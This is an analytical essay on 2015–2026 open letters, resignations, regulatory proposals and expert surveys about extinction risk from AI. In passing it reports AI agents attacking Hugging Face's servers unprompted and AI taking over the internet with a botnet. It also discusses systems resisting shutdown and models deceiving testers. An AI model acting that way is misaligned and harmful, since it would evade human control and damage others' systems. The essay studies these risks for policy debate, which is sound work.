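| July 2026 | Regulation by the US government and a slower pace of development | Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies | The head of Anthropic published an essay with almost the same title as the letter, "Pacing the Frontier" |

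### From research to prohibition

The physicist Max Tegmark circulated the 2015 letter to find common ground between researchers who saw superintelligence as a serious existential risk and others who thought the press was being unfair to their field. Both groups could support research. A twelve-page document that came with the letter sorted the technical problems into four kinds. For a robot built to clear tables, verification means checking that it works as designed. Validity means checking that the design was right, since a robot designed only to empty the table might throw the plates away. Security means keeping hackers out, and control means being able to correct the robot after a mistake.

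The signatories of the pause letter wanted companies to spend the six months writing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause made little sense then. He compares studying the models of 2023 for signs of danger to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because those models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive much. His point is reasonable for laboratory research, but auditors and officials also need time to learn their jobs, and they could have started in 2023.

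The May 2023 statement demanded less than the earlier pause letter. It proposed no measures, which helps explain why the heads of three leading companies signed it but not the letter.

The 2025 statement is much stricter, but its signatories didn't say who would judge whether scientists agree, or how much public support is enough. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban, so a person could sign the statement and still oppose their bill.

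The July 2026 letter was milder still. According to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*, the signatories urged the US government to rein in the big technology companies and slow AI down enough to keep it safe. The letter is notable mainly because its signatories worked for AI companies.

### Resignations and warnings in autumn 2026

OpenAI staff had left over safety before, including Anthropic's founders, who thought they could build AI more responsibly. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, also left in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

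Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge dataset. In a post quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

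Coxon told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction because they weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level. But he told the Wall Street Journal that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times Australia. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried that pressure to win would lead companies to skip steps later. His account is useful evidence of what his colleagues feared, but he didn't report a particular failure, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

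Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (getting it to act as people intend). Scripps News reported his figure as under 10%, which contradicts the post as quoted by International Business Times Australia. In a follow-up, Hubinger pointed to a company risk report, according to which present AI is unlikely to gain that kind of power.

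Coxon and Hubinger made slightly different claims. Coxon wrote that extinction "could" happen by about 2030 but gave no probability. Hubinger gave one, for a period ending in 2036. His figure is a personal judgement, so it is open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to all such numbers.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days after Coxon resigned. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he had criticised people who called for "extreme actions" in 2023 and 2024 without enough evidence. By September he thought companies must slow down, both because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as companies used it to build the next generation of AI. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do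 hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People could recover from such a disaster, but Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing if more powerful systems lacked safeguards.

He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as some banks do with supervisors. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon did the same.

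Company insiders and outside scientists also issued a joint warning in a 28 September paper. Its authors include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead and because AI could bring great benefits. He wants Congress to slow the leading companies instead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles for a law:

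1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. All frontier companies would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later frontier models, except for safety work.
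5. Regulators could stop companies from passing set levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. If each model immediately helps to build the next, people may have no time to study any of them. A waiting period gives them a few months to study each one. The fifth principle could be the strictest or the weakest, because Amodei lets an expert agency set the levels.

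Anthropic also voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

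Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want limits on how much more capable than people a superintelligence may become, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is far beyond their understanding. For example, a ten-year-old who inherits a bank might employ an honest manager and still have no idea whether to approve his decisions.

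Altman and Brockman also want companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they favour using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 20 means the model does about as well as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options for each next piece of text, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate and tends to improve as models become more capable. But language models have predicted text better than people for years, so the score is a poor way to compare their intelligence with ours. It also doesn't directly show whether a model can deceive its testers.

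### Experts who disagree

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with Hinton and Bengio, responded to the May 2023 statement that it was premature to discuss how to make human-level AI safe before anyone had a basic design for even "dog-level AI". He compared this to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He also argued that intelligence doesn't produce a desire to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers needn't build that desire into machines.

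The turbojet comparison was stronger in 2023 than it is now. LeCun still thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, but the models have become agents that can attack a company's servers without being told to, so engineers have real failures to study. Amodei didn't want more time in 2023 but does now, and he gives much the same reason. LeCun's point about domination answers the fear of an AI that wants power for its own sake, but it is a weaker answer to Russell's example of a system that resists being switched off because it couldn't then calculate digits of pi.

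Andrew Ng, who co-founded the deep learning project Google Brain, said in 2015 that worrying about evil superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he called the proposed pause a terrible idea. He argued that only governments could enforce it, and that having them halt technologies they don't understand would harm competition and set a bad precedent. He thought rules on transparency and auditing would be more practical.

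The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought language models had little to do with superintelligence, but he signed the pause letter because he was worried about existing systems. In his view, even a mediocre AI can do great harm if it is unreliable and people connect it to important systems, or if criminals use it to mass-produce convincing lies. Governments therefore don't need to know when general AI will arrive before they act.

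Critics of the November proposals disagreed about whether they went too far. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei would give officials the power to shut AI down without explaining who would hold them accountable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which reports his comments, takes its title from his verdict on the plan. His worry is reasonable for the second and fifth principles, which would give regulators wide discretion, but courts and legislatures can limit that discretion, as they do with drug regulators.

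Casar thought slowing down was too little and repeated his call for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supported much of the plan but suspected companies could satisfy it easily. He wrote that Anthropic already had one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and another as its real policy, and that companies had not given embedded evaluators the full access promised. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that every country joined.

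### Whether company leaders warn for their own benefit

Some critics think company leaders exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Others accuse them of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect them from competitors. Both charges could be true of the same company, but the evidence for each is different.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, makes the second charge most often and also makes some of the first. In May 2025 he said that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about" but that Anthropic was exaggerating them, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). That October he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He expects a federal testing agency to hold new models in a queue while China catches up.

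Regulation can give large companies an advantage. A rule that costs $20 million a year to follow would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. Amodei says his law would apply only to frontier companies, which would remove most of this advantage. Le Pogam replies that such a law would still let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out.

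Much therefore depends on how the law defines a frontier company. After the November essay, Sacks claimed that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the rules to apply to models that take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Today's leading models take about 10²⁷, 100 times as many, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Sacks argued that a start-up would probably have to follow all the rules even if it only adapted a freely available model of that size.

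If the lobbyists did ask for this, it is better evidence of capture than anything in Amodei's essays, because it would burden smaller firms that he says he wants to spare. A more innocent explanation is that they took the figure from the European Union's AI Act, which already uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks. But they could have chosen the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which is ten times higher. The draft text would show whether Sacks is right and whether it exempts small companies in some other way.

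A gap between what a company says in public and what it asks for in private would also support the charge, and OpenAI has provided one example. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models, and the next month TIME reported that his company had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act that could affect its existing products. However, both actions fit a principle that OpenAI's leaders had already stated. In a note quoted in The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they argued against applying the standards needed for superintelligence to much weaker technology. They may have meant it, but the principle also served OpenAI's commercial interests, because it was selling the weaker technology.

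The timing of the statements is weaker evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for a slower race in September, his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, and the second essay came eleven days later, as Google was releasing strong new models. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% that day (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*), but they had fallen the week before, and other news about the company was circulating. A leader might publish such an essay at that time either because he expected to benefit from a slowdown or because fast progress frightened him.

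Several facts count against the idea that the warnings are only marketing. Coxon gave up shares he would have received by staying two more months. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Bengio is an academic. Amodei also opposes two things a company looking for protection would probably want. He doesn't want a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones, and he doesn't think following the law should shield a company from lawsuits. The six-week delay is also a real burden, though a company with a large lead can bear it more easily than one that is behind.

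The motives may still be mixed. Coxon's testimony suggests that people at Anthropic believe what they say, but someone who sincerely fears AI can still prefer rules that suit her employer. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but still thinks he shouldn't be the one to set the pace. That seems right, and it is a good reason to let legislators and independent experts write the details of the rules.

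People's motives for warning about AI don't settle whether the danger is real, but they matter when a claim has to be taken on trust. Hubinger's estimate depends partly on trust in him, so his employer's interests are relevant to how much weight it deserves. Amodei cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which relies much less on trust in him. The sceptics also have interests, though their arguments may still be correct. LeCun worked for Meta when he dismissed the 2023 warnings, and Meta was giving away models that strict rules might have restricted. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups.

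### What a list of signatories cannot show

The nearly 1,400 people who signed the July 2026 letter are about 14% of those who could have signed if that group numbered 10,000, and 1.4% if it numbered 100,000. These percentages don't measure how many employees agree with the letter, because some who agree may never have seen it or may have worried about what their managers would think. Coxon claims that senior researchers express fears privately that they tone down in public. If so, the signatures understate the concern. But worried people are more likely to pass a letter to worried friends, which makes the signers look more typical than they are.

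Signatories may also disagree about the danger. Marcus signed the pause letter because of unreliable existing systems, while others signed because they feared superintelligence. The organisers of the 2015 letter deliberately chose a request that people on both sides could accept. Lists of signatories can also be wrong. An early version of the pause letter's list included LeCun, who hadn't signed.

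The signatures of Bannon and Prince Harry show that the 2025 statement appealed to people with very different politics, but the two men know no more than other laymen about whether scientists can control a superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio know the field well, but so does LeCun, who disagrees with them. Finding out how many AI researchers take each side requires choosing researchers without knowing their opinions and asking them all the same question.

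## Surveys of AI researchers

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 senior AI researchers when they thought superintelligence would arrive. All were Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an honor for distinguished work. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

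### The 2016 dispute

Etzioni presented these answers in September 2016 in the MIT Technology Review article *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He blamed frightening headlines about AI largely on Bostrom and his book *Superintelligence*.

But Etzioni had only asked when superintelligence would arrive, and someone can think it is 40 years away and also think it might kill everyone. AI Impacts notes that Stuart Russell, who had been warning about the danger for years, had answered "more than 25 years". Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that Bostrom's book was influential because of its explanation of the danger, which Etzioni hadn't addressed. According to FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, they also found Etzioni's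 results similar to those of the earlier survey he was disputing. Etzioni apologised, and the magazine added his response to the article.

The earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, first circulated in 2014), also had a weakness. Some of its 170 respondents were delegates to a conference on general AI, who replied more often than other groups and expected general AI sooner, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

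Late dates for human-level AI aren't a strong reason to wait, either. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They still wanted research to begin because making such systems safe might take decades. He also noted that top-cited AI scientists had, on average, put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 8%, a figure closer to what Etzioni wanted to know.

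### Four rounds of the same questions

Katja Grace has led four surveys for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The surveys used nearly identical questions and invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In the main question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

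*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) the third. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. An article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the fourth round's main results.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Want safety research prioritised "more" or "much more" | Median probability of extinction or similar |
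|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | just under half | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | about 70% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% | 10% |

The 5% figure for 2016 comes from a slightly different question, about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction as the example. The mean answer to the main question was 16.2% in 2023 and 18.3% in 2024.

The researchers also estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, they gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. In the 2024 round, they gave it the same chance of happening by 2042.

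Even the most recent survey answers were given 19 months before the attack on Hugging Face, so none of them show how researchers reacted to it.

### What researchers want society to do

Respondents were asked "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", relative to its current priority, and chose from five answers ranging from "much less" to "much more". They did not have to say what should receive less money in return.

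Safety research also covers much more than extinction. AI Impacts defined it as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Its examples included long-term existential risks, making AI systems easier to interpret, and policy research on how the public can benefit from AI. A researcher who thinks extinction from AI is an absurd idea could answer "more" because she wants to understand why a medical model makes mistakes. Researchers in most fields would also like society to value research more.

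Even so, the share of researchers who wanted safety research to have more priority rose by over 20 points between 2016 and 2022. Respondents were comparing the right level of priority with the present one, which had been rising. If their views had stayed the same while safety research grew, more of them should have become satisfied, so the increase suggests that their views changed.

The share of researchers wanting more AI safety research rose by only about one percentage point between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT came out between them and the expected date of human-level AI became about 12 years earlier. Perhaps most people who could be persuaded already had been, or perhaps researchers' support for this work doesn't depend much on when they expect powerful AI.

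A large majority of surveyed researchers backed more safety research, the mildest of the five demands, but they split almost evenly over whether AI should speed up or slow down. In 2024 AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make researchers most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

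The researchers also worried more about other harms than about loss of control. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Nearly half (46%) thought so of powerful AI with badly chosen goals, but these results give little support to the claim that AI researchers see loss of control as the main problem.

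### Why the median and the mean differ

Suppose five researchers put the risk at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 16.2%, because the highest answer pulls it up and no answer can be low enough to offset that, since a risk can't be below zero.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports from the 2023 survey's data that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that in the 2024 round a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That fairly describes the numbers, although a government could reasonably want to reduce the risk whether it was 2% or 20%.

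Whether the mean or the median is more useful depends on why the answers differ. If every researcher is equally likely to be right, the mean is better, because it is the chance of disaster one would get by picking a researcher at random and trusting their estimate. The median is safer if the people who wrote 70% did so carelessly or to make a point, but nobody knows how many did.

The median can also exaggerate a change. It doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few choose 6% or 8%. If 49 out of 100 researchers say 10% or more and the rest say 5%, the median is 5%. If two of the rest move up to 10%, the median becomes 10%. In 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% across all versions of the question, so the result was close to the point where the median jumps. The doubling is therefore poor evidence that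 researchers now think the risk is twice as high.

### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the main question. The first was about future AI advances causing human extinction or similar disempowerment. The second was about the same outcomes resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. The third was the same as the first but limited to the next 100 years.

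Every disaster in the second version also counts in the first, so answers to the second should be no higher. But in 2022 and 2023 the median answer was 10% for the second and 5% for the first. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit should also lower the answer, but the 2023 median with the limit was still 5%. These results suggest that many respondents were expressing a rough level of worry rather than a calculated probability.

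The wording of a question changes the predicted dates even more. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every job. The questions are similar, but the answers were 2047 and 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts such effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

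More troublingly, people may write 5% when they mean something tiny. In one study, some respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that a researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt she had to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also asks what the many answers of 10% and 50% would then mean. Her reply is convincing about the higher answers but less so about the lower ones, since people who have never thought about the question may pick 5% just because it sounds small.

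Reports of the results often change the wording again. Gizmodo reported that leading AI scientists saw a 5% chance that AI would become uncontrollable and "wipe out humanity". In November 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI put the median view at "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate*. The question the researchers answered was broader and included futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power. Grace thinks many respondents may have had such futures in mind, and some wrote in dangers other than extinction. The survey can't show how much of the 10% is for everybody dying.

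### Whether worried researchers reply more often

Nine out of ten people who received the 2024 invitation didn't complete the survey. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried the field is.

In a discussion of the third round called *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated how much this could matter by supposing that researchers who are concerned about the risk are three times as likely to respond. The same assumption can be applied to the 2024 round. If 260 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 52 of them reply along with 49 of the other 740, the response rate is about 10% and about half of the replies say 10% or more. AI Impacts got those same results, but the true share in this example is only 26%.

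So even if a strong bias had doubled the headline result, a quarter of AI researchers would still see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster. For the true share to be 5%, worried researchers would have to be about 20 times as likely to reply as the others.

AI Impacts has several reasons to think the real bias is much smaller. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The organisers paid respondents, typically $50, so that people with no special interest would take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left because extinction came up. Most usefully, AI Impacts looked separately at researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and found that their median estimate was also 5%.

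That last check rules out the idea that committed campaigners produced the 2023 median, but it also shows that people who had barely considered the matter gave the same answer as everyone else. It can't detect sceptics who never opened the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Twelve people used it, and two of them objected to what such research might lead to, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Twelve people are too few to estimate how common this objection is.

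Grace's defence mainly concerns the 2023 round, which had a response rate of 15%. The rate fell to 10% a year later, so the latest median could be more biased than the earlier ones and warrants more caution.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complained instead that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens it. It also pointed out the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. The wording may well have some influence, but respondents could write 0%, and half of the 2023 sample answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any about extinction. Grace argues that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then add bias to please the funders.

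*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at the Harvard event, asked a similar question before the talk, gave a median answer in the 40–60% range. This gives some idea of survey results when respondents select themselves. People who come to hear about existential risk are a very different group from people who have published a paper on machine learning, though the wording and date of the surveys also differed.

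### Surveys that ask something else

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 people who work on language processing, the field that produced chatbots, whether they agreed with a series of statements, rather than asking them for probabilities. Of these people, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The statement was about catastrophe, not extinction, and "plausible" is vague, so two people who both put the chance at 2% could give opposite answers.

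Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts helps explain why the numbers vary so widely. The experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried. Broadly, some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. This idea underlies Russell's example of the machine that calculates pi. Yet 78% of the experts, including many who hadn't heard of the term, agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

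The largest of these surveys, by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), a team led from University College London, heard from more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked an open question about their concerns. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main one. This need not contradict AI Impacts, because the question measures which concerns are most on researchers' minds, not how likely they think each one is. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% can still write down disinformation because she sees it every day. The 3% figure is good evidence that AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but many of them could still think it possible.

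The response rate in that survey was only 4%, which is a problem. AI Impacts also criticises its organisers for not explaining clearly how they chose whom to invite, though AI Impacts runs a rival survey and so isn't a neutral judge.

A 2025 Pew Research Center study found that 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of US adults. Such optimism is compatible with taking the risk seriously. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. More than half of Pew's experts also worried that the government would regulate AI too little, while a smaller share worried that it would regulate too much.

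Two media polls from autumn 2026 are more recent but much smaller. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers in early October, and almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that AI capable of improving itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Even a random sample this small could be off by ten points, so the 40% figure doesn't show that support for slowing down has grown since AI Impacts measured 34%.

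The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction from AI, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, while others thought it low and the evidence very weak. A third group said nobody knows enough to give an estimate. Surveys that require a number tend to miss this group, because its members must either skip the question or give a figure they don't believe.

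### Whether building AI makes someone a good forecaster

AI Impacts sampled only people who had published research, which is a sensible and checkable standard. But it includes people who work on narrow problems such as recognising road signs, and it probably leaves out many who build the most advanced models, because the leading companies now publish less. Palisade Research has interviewed some of those people. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, so the interviews don't show what such researchers think in general.

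Even a perfect sample would not fix the problem Muehlhauser raised in 2014, which is that few AI scientists have any training in long-range forecasting. Their expertise is in building AI systems. Muehlhauser cited a review of more than 1,000 technology forecasts in which statistical models and trends tended to do better than expert opinion. But no such trend gives a date for human-level AI, let alone the probability that it kills people.

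The researchers' record on dates is not reassuring. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019. Researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved their date for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the change may be chance. Four years later, the date in AI Impacts' survey was 2047. Researchers were right to change their minds after seeing ChatGPT, but if a single year of progress in their own field moved their forecast by over a decade, they had not anticipated that progress.

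Forecasting extinction is even harder. Machine learning researchers are well placed to judge whether AI can become far more capable and whether it would then resist correction. But the risk also depends on how companies, armies and governments behave, and a specialist in image recognition knows no more, and perhaps less, about that than a historian or a diplomat.

The people who run the survey accept much of this. They wrote that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". In the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, Grace called the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" more telling than the exact percentage. The survey refutes the claim that only outsiders and cranks take the risk seriously, and it gives governments a reason to look into the matter, but its estimates aren't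 precise enough for a calculation like Jones's.

When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026, their median answer was also 10%. But 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and he thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. Anyone who cites their answers alongside the survey may be counting the same evidence twice.

These estimates are also hard to use in arguments for or against regulation because, as a commenter on Hanania's article points out, some optimistic researchers may expect governments to restrict dangerous AI in time. A researcher who answers 2% because she expects strict laws might answer 20% if she didn't. Researchers were asked what will happen, not what would happen if governments did nothing, so a low answer doesn't show that governments needn't act.

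## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

People who answer a survey like AI Impacts' don't have to defend their numbers. In a forecasting tournament, participants write out their reasons, read opposing arguments and revise their estimates, and the organisers score at least some of the answers. The organisers of an expert panel question the same people repeatedly, so they can see who changes their mind and whose forecasts come true. If survey answers vary so widely because respondents haven't thought hard about the question, these methods should reduce the disagreement, but they have hardly done so on extinction from AI.

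### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on AI and other dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. FRI later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. The tournament had 59 questions.

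Tournament organizers in 2022 could not pay forecasters for being right about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. For the distant questions, FRI therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and got higher scores the closer they came. FRI also gave prizes for good written reasons.

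The hope, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to the same predictions. Their median estimates for AI remained far apart:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
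| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' 3% is close to the 5% that AI Impacts got the same year from a question that also covered permanent disempowerment. The superforecasters' figure is about an eighth of the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and even though they were offered money for persuading others.

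In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when their forecasts could not soon be proved wrong. Those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is decent evidence that the worried participants looked for confirmation, but the sceptics may have done so too.

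The expert group was also unusual. Commenters on FRI's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so their 3% figure is a poor estimate of what AI experts in general think.

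The two groups were much closer on what to do. In a summary written with FRI, Rose Hadshar reports how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the different existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. AI came second only once, behind nuclear weapons, when superforecasters were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks. Although the questions compared AI only with other existential risks, not with hospitals or schools, people who put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% still thought it deserved more work.

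### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some readers thought the two sides had not talked enough. One participant recalled that feedback from teammates usually took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller study that gave people a better chance to persuade each other.

FRI recruited 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the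 other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

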